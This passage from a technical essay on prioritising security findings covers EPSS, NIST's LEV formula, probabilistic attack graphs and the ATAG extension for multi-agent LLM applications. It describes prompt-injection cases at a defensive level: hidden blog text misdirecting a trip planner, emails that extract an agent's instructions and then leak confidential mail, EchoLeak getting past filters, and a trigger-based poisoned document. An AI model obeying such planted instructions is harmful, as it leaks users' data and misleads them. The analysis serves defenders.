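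CISA's catalogue gives a security team a short list that needs no interpretation, but it leaves a lot out. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited CVEs against those machines. Only 12 of the 61 were in the catalogue. Some of the other 49 may affect products that CISA considers outside its remit. VulnCheck also publishes a competing list, so it benefits from showing that the official one is incomplete.

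CISA itself no longer sets deadlines by the catalogue alone. Its directive of June 10, 2026 made the catalogue one of four factors (CISA, 2026). The others are whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Public exposure is a question of reachability, and an agency cannot tell from a catalogue of past attacks whether its own systems are exposed.

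### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

Mell and Spring propose a way to estimate what the lists miss. (Spring also led the criticism of the CVSS formula.) Their measure, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), is the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a given CVE. It uses only the CVE's past EPSS scores.

The idea is to ask how likely it is that a vulnerability has escaped exploitation in every 30-day period since EPSS first scored it. If its score was 5% at the start of one period, it had a 95% chance of getting through that period. Multiplying the chances for all the periods gives the probability that it got through them all, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that it did not:

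LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score on the first day of a period. If the last period is incomplete, its score is reduced in proportion to the period's length. Twelve periods at 5% give 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, so a weakness that doesn't look urgent in any month can still have a nearly even chance of being exploited over a year.

One of the paper's examples is a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy. Its EPSS score peaked at 0.16 and was around 0.05 for most of its history. After 20 periods, its LEV was 0.70. A team that fixed only vulnerabilities with an EPSS score above 0.2 would never have fixed this one.

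Mell and Spring suggest that a team take the highest of three numbers for each CVE: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it appears on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. They also used LEV to check such lists, and found that many of the several hundred CVEs with a LEV of almost 1 were missing from the lists they tested. But even a list of every CVE with a LEV above 0.1 would cover less than 60% of CISA's catalogue. Most CVEs have very low probabilities, but there are so many of them that attackers still exploit a good number, and LEV can't identify which.

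The "≥" in the formula depends on the claim that EPSS scores are, if anything, too low. Mell and Spring say the model doesn't account for past exploitation, so its scores don't rise after an attack, even though an attack makes further attacks more likely. This is slightly too strong for version 3, which used membership of the KEV catalogue as one of its inputs but not the sensors' own record of earlier attacks. Leaving out that record can also make the estimate too high. If a flaw has gone a year without an attack, this is some evidence that attackers don't want it, but the formula counts the thirteenth month as a new, independent chance of attack.

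For example, if EchoLeak's EPSS score had stood at 7.2% ever since publication (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), its LEV would be about 0.7, although there is no known case of an attacker using it. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify small errors if it wrongly treats the periods as independent, and that its margin of error is unknown. Measuring that margin would require data on when attackers first exploited each of a large set of CVEs. No such data is public, and NIST has asked companies for it.

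### Why red-team findings fit badly

EPSS, the KEV catalogue and LEV all identify vulnerabilities by CVE number, which most red-team findings on agents don't have. If a company discovers that its own support agent forwards customer records when it receives a certain kind of email, the company has no shared product to list in a public catalogue and will probably just change the agent.

Version 1 of EPSS might have worked a little better here, because it was a formula with 16 inputs that anyone could put in a spreadsheet and apply to an unpublished flaw. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the group gave up that flexibility in version 2 to improve accuracy. Even the old formula would have been of doubtful use for AI findings, because its designers fitted it to attacks on conventional software.

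Ordinary software flaws have a similar problem when AI finds them in bulk. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which its model Claude looked for vulnerabilities in software. By Garrity's count, 126 of them, or about one in 180, had become published CVEs by mid-2026, and attackers had exploited one of those. Exploitation data could therefore help rank only a tiny fraction of the findings. Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams that expect a surge of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, which makes sense once those vulnerabilities have CVE numbers. The figures don't establish Garrity's conclusion that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped, because the project was only months old and a count that depends on CVE numbers would miss attacks on the other 22,893 findings.

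Giving every agent finding a number wouldn't be enough. EPSS can learn because thousands of organisations run the same products and attackers use the same exploits against many of them. The sensors mostly rely on signatures, patterns that identify a known attack. A prompt injection is ordinary language that an attacker can reword endlessly. It may also work against only one company's combination of model, tools and permissions, in which case sensors elsewhere would never detect it, however easy it was to carry out.

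Another mismatch is that an EPSS score gives the probability of an attempt against anyone, anywhere, rather than against a particular organisation. It doesn't account for that organisation's defences, as Koscinski and colleagues note, or for the damage an attack would do. For a common web server, the score is still a tolerable guide to an organisation's own chances of being attacked. But the model behind the score is trained on other people's products, which offer little evidence about an agent that exists in only one company.

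### Attacks on AI products

Attackers have started to exploit the software that people use to build and run agents. Garrity counts 28 vulnerabilities in AI products among the 495 that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, or nearly 6%. The longer edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists the products, including Ollama (which runs language models on a user's own machine), the agent OpenClaw, and tools for building agents and automated workflows, such as Langflow, Flowise, Dify and n8n.

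VulnCheck saw 10 of the 28 attacked on its own bait machines, which is better evidence than a second-hand report. In the Langflow attacks, intruders got in through two flaws, neither of which was in CISA's catalogue. They collected passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and tried to move to other machines.

These cases show that attackers find AI systems worth attacking, but they provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection. The Langflow intruders broke into a server and then did what intruders have done on servers for years. Nothing in VulnCheck's account suggests that they got a model to misuse its tools. An attacker who did that through a hostile web page, without exploiting any catalogued flaw, would not add to the count of 28.

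A team could still use the data for part of its list. If a red team breaks an agent through a known flaw in Langflow, the finding has a CVE number and a history of attacks, so it should go near the top. The count of 28 doesn't help rank a finding in which the agent obeys a planted calendar invitation, and it would be a mistake to put that finding below the Langflow one merely because it has no such record.

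### Attacks that nobody notices

Ranking weaknesses by observed attacks depends on someone detecting those attacks. Defenders' sensors report what their makers programmed them to look for, and different observers see different attacks. Across the 495 vulnerabilities in Garrity's count, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one, and CISA was first for 19. If nobody has reported attacks on a weakness, attackers may be ignoring it or using it without being detected.

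The maintainers of EPSS accept this objection. They write that "absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence", in an answer to users that Mell and Spring reprint, and advise anyone who has evidence of an attack to trust it over the score. They reply that the objection explains why a forecast is useful. A catalogue omits any flaw that nobody has caught an attacker using. EPSS can compare that flaw with thousands that attackers did use, and give it a high score if it resembles them.

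This is a good reply for conventional software, but it has one weakness. If sensors often miss a certain kind of attack, a model trained on detected attacks will have few examples of it and will score the vulnerabilities used in such attacks too low. Jacobs and colleagues concede that their sources may not cover all types of vulnerability evenly, and that this could distort what the model learns.

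The reply mostly fails for agents, because there is no comparable collection of exploited and unexploited findings to train a model on. Attacks on agents are probably also harder to detect, since a hijacked agent uses its own tools with the permissions its owner gave it, and stealing a file can look much like normal work. Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of real EchoLeak attacks is reassuring only if its records would have shown such an attack.

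A confirmed attack on a similar agent is therefore a strong reason to fix a finding sooner, but a lack of reported attacks is, for now, a poor reason to delay a fix. A team that wants to move a finding down its list needs to show where the attacker's path is blocked.

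## Third view: trace the attacker's path and estimate its probability

An attack graph maps the steps that could take an attacker from a starting position, such as a computer on the internet, to a goal, such as control of a database. It shows where the attacker's path is open and where something blocks it. Researchers have built these graphs for computer networks since the 1990s. By giving each step a probability, they can estimate how likely an attacker is to reach the goal, instead of assuming the answer or inferring it from attacks on other organisations.

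### Why the path matters

A severe flaw that nobody can reach may matter less than a mild one that anyone can reach. Severity scores can't show this, because each score describes one flaw on its own. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) warns that low scores can mislead an administrator when an attacker could combine the flaws to take over something critical.

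dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, quotes a 2015 remark by John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists; attackers think in graphs." In dos Santos's own example, an artificial company network, three findings that looked "Medium" in isolation became "Critical" once a graph showed that they lay on a path to control of the whole network. This was a single run in a synthetic lab, so it illustrates the argument but says nothing about how often such chains occur.

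Tracing the path can also move findings down the list. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) tested its attack-graph software on part of a real network with seven hundred users. A scanner found four flaws on the workstations. An outsider could exploit one, in an image-processing library, to reach users' files. The other three were in the operating system's kernel, and exploiting them required an account on the machine, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched the image-processing library but could leave the kernel flaws alone, so they didn't have to restart machines that normally ran for months.

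That decision was sound only as long as outsiders had no other way onto the workstations. Anyone who found another way in could have used the remaining flaws to take full control.

### From hand-drawn graphs to software

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) describes an early version of the method, developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Scanners at the time checked each machine against a "laundry list" of known weaknesses, but didn't show how those weaknesses could lead to a break-in.

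Their system takes three inputs. Attack templates break known attacks into small steps and state the conditions for each. A configuration file describes the machines and the connections between them. An attacker profile describes the attacker's skills, tools and initial access. The software matches the templates to the network, for instance by working backwards from the goal. Each node in the resulting graph is a stage of an attack, and each edge is an action that moves the attacker to another stage. Some of these actions come from unwitting helpers, such as an employee who opens an attachment.

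Because of the profile, reachability depends on who is attacking. Swiler and Phillips suggest that a business might accept a fairly high chance of a break-in by a "national-scale" effort, but only a small chance of one by an average attacker.

Each edge is labelled with the resources an attacker needs for that step or its probability of success. The software finds the most likely path by replacing each probability *p* with −log *p*. Adding these values along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path becomes the shortest one, which standard route-finding algorithms can find quickly. For example, two steps with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 have lengths of 1.61 and 0.51, for a total of 2.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

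Red teams continued to draw attack graphs by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They used a model checker, a program engineers use to look for errors in circuits and protocols. The user describes the network and states a property that should always hold, such as "no intruder gets full control of the database server". If the property can fail, an ordinary model checker returns one sequence of steps that breaks it, but Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to return every such sequence.

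The drawback was size, because each node recorded the state of the entire network, and the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of machines. Their first example had two target machines and 101 reachable states, and the software built the graph in about five seconds. Adding two machines, four attack steps and some new vulnerabilities raised the number of reachable states to 6,190. That graph had 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

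### Facts, rules and goals

MulVAL avoids this growth by recording individual facts instead of whole states. Its input consists of facts about the network and rules about how attacks work. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a NIST report, demonstrate it on a small company network. The facts, in plain English, are these:

- The attacker is on the internet.
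- The outer firewall lets internet traffic reach the web server.
- The web server runs a version of the Apache software with a flaw that can give an outsider control.
- The inner firewall lets the web server, and nothing else, contact the database server.
- The database server runs a version of the MySQL software with a similar flaw.

Two rules are enough to analyse this network. An attacker who can send traffic to a service with such a flaw can run code on the machine hosting it. An attacker who can run code on a machine can send traffic to anything that machine may contact. When all of a rule's preconditions are true, its conclusion becomes a new fact.

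Suppose the attacker wants to run code on the database server. The software applies the first rule to the web server and finds that the attacker can run code there. The second rule then gives the attacker access to the database server, and applying the first rule again gives control of it. If the inner firewall blocked the web server too, the second rule would no longer apply to the database server, so the attacker could not reach the goal, and the administrator could identify the exact precondition that failed.

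Users can also give MulVAL a policy that states who may read or change which data, and MulVAL then reports every way an attacker could break that policy. Its rules describe general methods of attack rather than particular flaws, so they rarely need to change when someone discovers a new flaw. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) has since added rules for AI agents.

### Multiplying and combining probabilities

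The graph so far shows only that an attack is possible. *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Lingyu Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) uses such graphs to estimate how likely an attack is. It gives each step an individual score, *p*, the probability that an attacker can and will carry it out once all its preconditions hold. This probability depends on the attacker's skill and resources, and on which targets and methods they choose. The paper then calculates a cumulative score, *P*, the probability that the attacker reaches the step and succeeds at it.

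If a step *e* needs two conditions, the probabilities multiply:

P(e) = P(c₁) × P(c₂) × p(e)

If either of two independent steps can bring about a condition *c*, the formula is:

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂)

The subtraction avoids counting attackers twice if they would succeed at both steps.

Singhal and Ou give the Apache flaw a probability of 0.2 and the MySQL flaw 0.6. An attacker on the internet has to exploit both to control the database server, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A chain's probability can never be higher than that of its least likely step. The MySQL flaw has the higher CVSS score (8.5 against 7.6), but Singhal and Ou point out that it may add little risk in this network because an attacker would struggle to reach it.

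Next, they add employees' workstations, which can contact both servers and which run a web browser with a flaw. They estimate a 0.8 probability that a careless employee visits a malicious website, and a 0.5 probability that an employee visits the company's website after an attacker has taken it over. Once an employee opens a hostile page, the attack on the browser flaw succeeds with probability 0.9.

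The attacker takes over the company website with probability 0.2, so the route through it leads an employee to a hostile page with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The "either" formula combines this with the malicious website:

0.8 + 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.82

Multiplying by 0.9 gives a probability of 0.74 that the attacker controls a workstation. To attack the database server, the attacker now needs control of either the web server or a workstation:

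0.2 + 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.79

Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.47. The flaw in the database server and its CVSS score haven't changed, but an attacker is now almost four times as likely to exploit it.

Singhal and Ou use these probabilities to compare four possible fixes.

| Change | Database server | Web server | Workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.74 |
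| Patch the database server | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Block workstations from the database server | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Patching the web server barely protects the database, because most of the danger comes through the workstations. A new firewall rule protects the database as much as patching every workstation would. Patching the database server removes all the known risk to it, but takes it out of service for a while. Singhal and Ou acknowledge that the best fix depends on the costs and on how much each machine matters.

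The table's 0.74 for workstations after the web server is patched appears to be a mistake. Attackers could no longer use the company website to compromise workstations, so the probability should fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The database server's 0.43 is consistent with 0.72 but not with 0.74.

### Why shared steps need more care

The last use of the "either" formula above was not quite valid. The formula requires the two routes to be independent, and these are not, since an attacker who controls the web server also has a better chance of controlling a workstation.

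The correct calculation treats the two cases separately. With probability 0.2, the attacker controls the web server and can already contact the database server. With probability 0.8, the attacker fails and has to take control of a workstation through the malicious website, which works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.776, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.466, compared with 0.474 from the simple method. The difference is small because the two routes have little in common.

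The error is larger if the two routes share more steps. Suppose the company blocks malicious websites, so that employees can encounter a hostile page only on the company's own site. The attacker's chance of controlling a workstation is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. The simple method gives a 0.27 chance of reaching the database server by either route and a 0.16 chance of controlling it. But any attacker who gets a workstation this way already controls the web server, so the workstations don't increase the chance of reaching the database server. The correct chance of controlling it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which the simple method overstates by more than a third.

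Two routes can also depend on the same skill. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker can go straight to a database server or go through a file server first. Both routes exploit the same flaw in the database server's file-transfer service (0.8) and use a remote login (0.9). Wang and colleagues treat each attempt as independent, which gives a probability of 0.87 that the attacker gets an ordinary account on the database server. Suppose instead that each attacker either always succeeds at a given technique or always fails at it. Going through the file server then doesn't improve the attacker's chances, and the probability is that of the direct route, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

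Within a single chain, this dependence makes success more likely. An attacker who uses the same two techniques on the file server and then on the database server has a 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52 chance of success if the attempts are independent, but a 0.72 chance if success on the first server guarantees success on the second. Treating steps as independent can make a long chain look safer than it is. This may apply to EchoLeak, since people who could defeat two of Copilot's filters were presumably more likely than most to defeat the third.

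Wang and colleagues left this problem for future work. Frigault and Wang (2008) addressed it by treating the attack graph as a Bayesian network, in which each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The table can show, for instance, that exploiting one flaw makes another easier to exploit. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product of the relevant table entries:

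P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its causes)

The overall probability is the sum of this product over every combination in which the attacker reaches the goal. The case-by-case calculation for the database server was a small example of this. It counted the web server only once, no matter how many routes passed through it.

### Updating the graph with evidence

A Bayesian network can also incorporate new evidence. If a monitoring system shows that an attacker controls the web server in the example, the probability rises from 0.74 to 0.81 for the workstations and from 0.47 to 0.60 for the database server.

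The calculation also works backwards. Suppose the administrator discovers that someone has taken over the database server. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the attacker also controls the web server is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.466 = 0.26. For the workstations, the same calculation gives 0.95, so investigators should look there first.

In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2012), Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray apply these networks to managing risk as it changes. They object that earlier attack graphs and attack trees did little to help people reason about causal dependencies.

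Frigault and colleagues also let the step probabilities change over time. Their model is a series of Bayesian networks, one for each period. A flaw becomes more dangerous as working exploits spread and less dangerous when a patch appears. In one version, once an attacker has exploited a flaw, the probability of exploitation in the next period becomes 1. They call this a simple choice and say more realistic ones exist. NIST's LEV formula instead assumes that periods are independent.

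Bayesian networks can't contain loops, but attack graphs often do. In the example, an attacker on a workstation can attack the web server, and from there attack the workstations. Wang and colleagues handle loops by counting only the first time an attacker reaches a given point, so going round the loop again doesn't raise the probability.

### Where the step probabilities come from

Many of these models take their probabilities from CVSS, because scores are available for most known flaws. But there is no standard way to convert a score into a probability. Singhal and Ou use only the attack complexity metric and assign 0.2 to high complexity, 0.6 to medium and 0.9 to low. Frigault and colleagues divide the whole base score by 10.

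The choice makes a large difference. Dividing by 10 gives the Apache flaw a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.2, and the MySQL flaw 0.85 instead of 0.6. The chance of exploiting one after the other becomes 0.65 instead of 0.12, more than five times as high for the same network and flaws.

Dividing the base score by 10 is hard to justify, because the score includes the damage an attack would do, and a flaw that exposes more data isn't easier to exploit. The complexity metric suits the graph better, but it has only three levels, which Singhal and Ou list as a problem. Neither paper tests its probabilities against records of real attacks.

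Swiler and Phillips suggest using such records along with experiments. Security staff could try attacks themselves, or put test networks on the internet, invite specialists to break in and count how often they succeed. EPSS scores need some care because they cover attempts against anyone, while an attack graph uses the probability that an attacker who has reached a particular machine will succeed there. A flaw deep inside a network could have a low EPSS score and still be easy for an intruder to use. A red team's success rate is closer in form to the probability used in the graph, though researchers disagree about how well it predicts real attacks.

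Some steps in an attack depend on what people do, and no database of flaws covers those steps. Swiler and Phillips propose polling experts, and in their example they put the chance that someone runs an emailed attachment at 0.9. Singhal and Ou would ask the administrator multiple-choice questions, such as how likely employees are to visit a malicious website, and convert the answers into probabilities. The 0.8 and 0.5 in their example are inputs of this kind. Administrators know their organisation, but few will have measured how often colleagues visit malicious sites, and some would be reluctant to report such visits.

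### Can the method handle large networks?

Early attack graphs grew so rapidly that it was doubtful the method would work outside a laboratory. The main response was to simplify the model of the attacker. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) assumes that none of an attacker's actions interferes with another. Under this assumption, the attacker never loses an advantage, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and the software has to record each advantage only once.

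MulVAL makes the same assumption. In 2005, it analysed scan results for 2,000 simulated machines in 15.8 seconds on a desktop computer. Singhal and Ou cite other work that built graphs for tens of thousands of machines within a minute by grouping those that can contact each other freely.

The assumption is sometimes wrong, because an attack can crash the service that the attacker needed or set off an alarm. Ignoring these effects makes the graph include some paths that would fail in practice. For a team deciding which findings it can safely postpone, including those paths is better than missing ones that would work.

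Calculating probabilities takes more work than finding paths. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues propose efficient algorithms for calculating them exactly in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*. Collecting the inputs may be harder. Singhal and Ou note that someone still has to gather detailed information about each exploit by hand, and in 2011 they considered it an open challenge to handle networks with hundreds of machines, each running several applications.

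### What if the graph is incomplete?

An attack graph can include only the machines, flaws and methods that someone has put into the model it is built from. Sheyner and colleagues proved that their graphs contain every attack possible in that model, which may not be every attack possible on the real system.

MulVAL's original rules covered 169 of 202 catalogued flaws in Red Hat Linux, or 84%. They left out flaws whose only effect was to expose or alter data, because the available database didn't specify which data. EchoLeak exposed data without giving the attacker control of a machine, so rules with the same gap would have missed it.

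MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, can allow for some undiscovered flaws. It adds a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn and checks whether an attacker could then break the policy. For a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds. Checking every pair of hypothetical flaws took 273 seconds.

The test shows how firmly a path is blocked. If one new flaw in a popular program might let an attacker reach one finding, while a second finding might stay out of reach even after any two new flaws, the administrator has good reason to worry more about the first finding. But the test covers only hypothetical flaws in programs included in MulVAL's model, and only attack methods included in its rules. It would miss an entirely new method of attack, as prompt injection once was.

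A path in the graph is better evidence than the lack of one. If the facts in the graph are right, a path shows that the attacker has a way through, and someone can test it. The lack of a path rules out only routes that use the flaws and methods included in the graph.

### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Some critics consider probabilities too abstract to be useful as a security measure. Wang and colleagues respond that a step's probability is the fraction of attackers who can and will carry it out, among those who have met its preconditions. The final figure is then the fraction of all attackers who reach the goal. This makes the numbers meaningful and, in principle, possible to check, but not necessarily accurate. Wang and colleagues based the values in their example on simple judgements, such as that one kind of attack takes more skill than another.

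A more practical reply is that a team only needs to compare its options. Sheyner and colleagues acknowledged that the detection probabilities in their example were arbitrary. They calculated that an intruder who always made the best choice would reach the database server undetected with probability 0.2. Monitoring the connection between the two servers cut this to 0.025, while monitoring the database server cut it only to 0.16. This gap is wide enough that monitoring the connection would still be the better fix even if the assigned probabilities were off by a good deal.

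The same is true of one of the shakier guesses in Singhal and Ou's network, the 0.8 probability that an employee visits a malicious website. Patching the workstations leaves the database server with a 0.12 probability of being compromised, whatever the probability of a visit. Patching the web server leaves it at 0.43 if the 0.8 guess is right, and would be the better choice only if the true probability of a visit were below about 0.22.

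Other inputs matter more and can reverse the order of the two fixes. If the two server flaws are given the probabilities from Frigault and colleagues' conversion, and everything else stays the same, patching the workstations leaves the database server at 0.65, while patching the web server leaves it at 0.61.

Swiler and Phillips expected the estimates to be "almost surely" too inaccurate to justify looking only at the single best path, so they recommended finding every path within a chosen margin of it. Steps that many of those paths share are likely to be weak points, even if nobody can say which path an attacker would choose. This makes the ranking less precise, but also less dependent on any single guess.

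## Attack graphs for AI agents

MulVAL's original rules did not cover attacks in which a model follows instructions on a web page. ATAG, an extension by Gandhi and colleagues, adds rules for such attacks. It covers applications in which several agents pass work to one another, and treats each agent much as MulVAL treats a machine on a network.

### Facts about agents and their models

The user describes the application with six kinds of fact:

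- Input agent: which agent takes the user's request.
- Output agent: which agent delivers the result, and whether the result is text or an action.
- Tools: what each agent can run.
- Links: which agents pass data to which, either directly or through shared storage.
- Outside contact: which agents exchange data with something on the internet, such as a website or a mail server.
- Missing guardrail: which agents lack a protection, such as a filter on incoming text.

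Two more facts record which model each agent runs on and an attack known to work on that model. For ordinary software, the CVE catalogue lists known flaws. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. Each record in their database covers one attack on one model version. It gives the tools and permissions involved, the kind of damage, a CVSS severity and, where a source reports one, the attack success rate. One record describes a single poisoned document that misdirects a small version of Meta's Llama 3 when a user's question contains a certain trigger. The attack succeeds 64% of the time.

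At the time of the ATAG paper, the database held 44 records on 37 model versions, little more than one attack per model. The records came from three papers and the researchers' own experiments. If ATAG finds no path through an application, this may be because nobody has recorded an attack on the model the application uses.

### The trip planner, step by step

The first of two test cases is a travel application with three agents that run in sequence. A city selection agent picks out the destination, dates and interests from the request. A travel research agent searches the web and compiles a guide, and an itinerary agent turns the guide into a plan. In the attack, a request for a trip to Palermo also contains an instruction to prefer a particular blog. The research agent visits the blog, where hidden text recommends a place the attacker chose, and the finished itinerary sends the traveller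 there.

ATAG has one rule for each step.

| What the attacker achieves | Facts that have to be true |
|---|---|
| The city selection agent accepts the planted instruction | It takes the user's request; it has no input filter; it runs on a given model; that model is open to planted links |
| The research agent acts on it | The city selection agent passes data to it; it has contact with the internet; it runs on a given model; that model is open to malicious outside content |
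| The itinerary agent gives false advice | The research agent passes data to it; it delivers the output; it runs on a given model; that model is open to doctored search results |

The second and third steps also require the step before. Since there is only one path, the attacker needs all 12 facts, and the developer can break the path by making any one of them false. Some can't realistically be changed, because a trip planner has to take requests and deliver itineraries. Cutting the research agent off from the internet would work, but the agent could then do little research. The less disruptive options are to put a filter on the first agent or to move one of the agents to a model without the recorded weakness.

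The graph is a less reliable guide to what those fixes achieve. Adding a filter makes the "missing guardrail" fact false and removes the whole path, even though filters can fail, as they did when EchoLeak got past three of them. The research agent's rule doesn't mention filters, so adding an obvious defence, such as a filter that checks web pages for hidden text, would not change the graph.

ATAG's rules also lack a fact for the attacker's access. MulVAL's network example began with an attacker on the internet, whereas ATAG's first rule applies to any agent that takes a user's request. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would get a sentence into another user's holiday request. A more plausible attacker would publish the blog and wait for the research agent to find it. But ATAG's rule for the research agent applies only if the attacker has already injected the city selection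 agent. If the city selection agent had a filter, the graph would show no path, even though the research agent could still find the blog.

### The email responder

The second case is an application that answers important emails. An orchestrator agent assigns work to four others, which fetch the mail, sort it by category, rank it by urgency, and draft and send replies. The attacker first sends test emails to see which ones get an answer. A later email gets the sorting agent to reveal its instructions, which the drafting agent includes in its reply. With that knowledge, the attacker writes an urgent-looking message that gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential mail and send back extracts.

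The graph has two harmful outcomes, leaked instructions and leaked mail. The attacker's access is realistic this time, because anyone can send an email. But the graph still starts with an injection into the orchestrator, the agent that takes the user's request, and treats the hostile email as a later step.

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack path they demonstrated, but they had written ATAG's rules to describe those attacks. The result therefore shows only that MulVAL's language can express attacks on agents.

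### How ATAG scores agents and paths

ATAG gives each agent a score:

Agent risk = number of interactions × attack success rate

The interactions stand in for the damage a compromised agent could do. ATAG scores paths separately. A rule's risk is the product of the success rates of the recorded weaknesses and the risks of any earlier goals that feed into it. A goal's risk is that of its riskiest incoming rule, multiplied by a score for that rule, which ATAG reads from a file. The paper gives no method for setting this score. The path's risk is the risk of its final goal.

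Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three attacks on the trip planner succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and that every rule's own score is 1. The first goal has a risk of 0.5, the second 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the third 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If each rule's own score were 0.9 instead, the third goal's risk would be about 0.17.

The steps in the invented example are unlikely to be independent, because all three agents run on the same model. If every attack that worked at the hardest step also worked at the other two, the true probability would be 0.5, about twice ATAG's figure. ATAG can also underestimate the probability because it takes only the riskiest rule. If two independent routes to a goal have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.20, an attacker has a 0.39 chance of reaching the goal, but ATAG would record 0.24.

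The published links in the email responder show a different problem with the agent scores. The table counts each agent's links and uses an invented success rate of 0.5 for every agent.

| Agent | Links to other agents | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 4 | 2.0 |
| Sorting agent | 4 | 2.0 |
| Ranking agent | 3 | 1.5 |
| Drafting agent | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fetching agent | 2 | 1.0 |

The drafting agent searches the mailbox and sends the stolen mail to the attacker, yet it scores no higher than an agent that only judges urgency. The score counts links between agents but not the drafting agent's contact with the mail server. The number of links is a poor measure of harm, though it may be a fair measure of how far an infection could spread.

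Gandhi and colleagues report no numerical ranking of paths for either application, so these figures can't be compared with theirs. They couldn't have used the database to produce a complete ranking for the email responder, because its record for the leak of instructions lists the success rate as "NA". Most of the other rates would come from papers that tested different models in different settings, while both applications ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. A success rate holds only for the conditions of its test. Gandhi and colleagues also didn't check whether the paths with high scores are the ones that real attackers use. For now, ATAG's graphs are more useful than its scores, because a developer can at least check whether each of the 12 facts is true.

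### Graphs built from test logs

Someone still has to write those facts down, but an automated red team already records everything it tries. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) turn such records into graphs. Their targets were websites and servers rather than AI agents, but a team with thousands of pages of agent test logs faces much the same task.

A language model reads the log of an AI penetration tester and picks out the important elements, such as a web address, a database or a flaw, and the connections between them. Software then removes loops and paths that lead to no flaw, and connects the rest to a single starting point. The system also caps the number of elements to discourage the model from inventing some.

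In place of a probability, each connection gets an effort score, a weighted average of three measures: how many messages, how much text and how much money the tester used before reaching the next flaw. The message part is

1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)

where m is the number of messages from this point to the flaw and J is the number in the whole log. In an invented log of 101 messages, a flaw 21 messages away scores 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. A high score therefore means an easy step, although the paper in one place describes high values as greater effort.

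The scores are inputs to a game between an attacker, who picks a route, and a defender, who picks places to inspect. The program looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the paper's worked example, the attacker goes through a database about two-thirds of the time and through a file upload otherwise, while the defender splits inspections between two points. The attacker succeeds 3.5% of the time.

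That 3.5% is a poor measure of reachability because it depends on how much work an AI tester did. A step that took the tester a hundred messages to discover could take one message for somebody who has read the write-up. The program also returns 0 both when the defender can always watch the only route and when the attacker can reach a flaw directly from the start, leaving the defender nowhere to inspect. A team that sorted findings by this number would put some of its most exposed flaws at the bottom.

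In five security exercises on real websites, the language models' attack graphs included 70% to 90% of the nodes that human experts had identified. The models took about a minute or less, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the experts. But GPT-4o missed the central flaw in one exercise. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the expert had marked two, partly because it counted parts of the tester's report as flaws.

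Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then gave the results back to the AI tester as advice and had it attack a practice server with a known flaw.

| Advice to the tester | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 |
| Summary filled in from a template | 3 of 15 |
| Summary written by a language model | 6 of 14 |

The improvement from 2 in 15 to 6 in 14 is promising but rests on few attempts. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in nine if the advice made no difference. The paper's headline comparison, from 20.0% to 42.9%, is between the two kinds of summary. In contests where AI teams attacked and defended at once, teams that gave advice only to their attacker lost more matches than they won against teams with no advice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept trying routes that had closed.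 Teams whose attacker and defender shared one graph won more matches than they lost in both contests.
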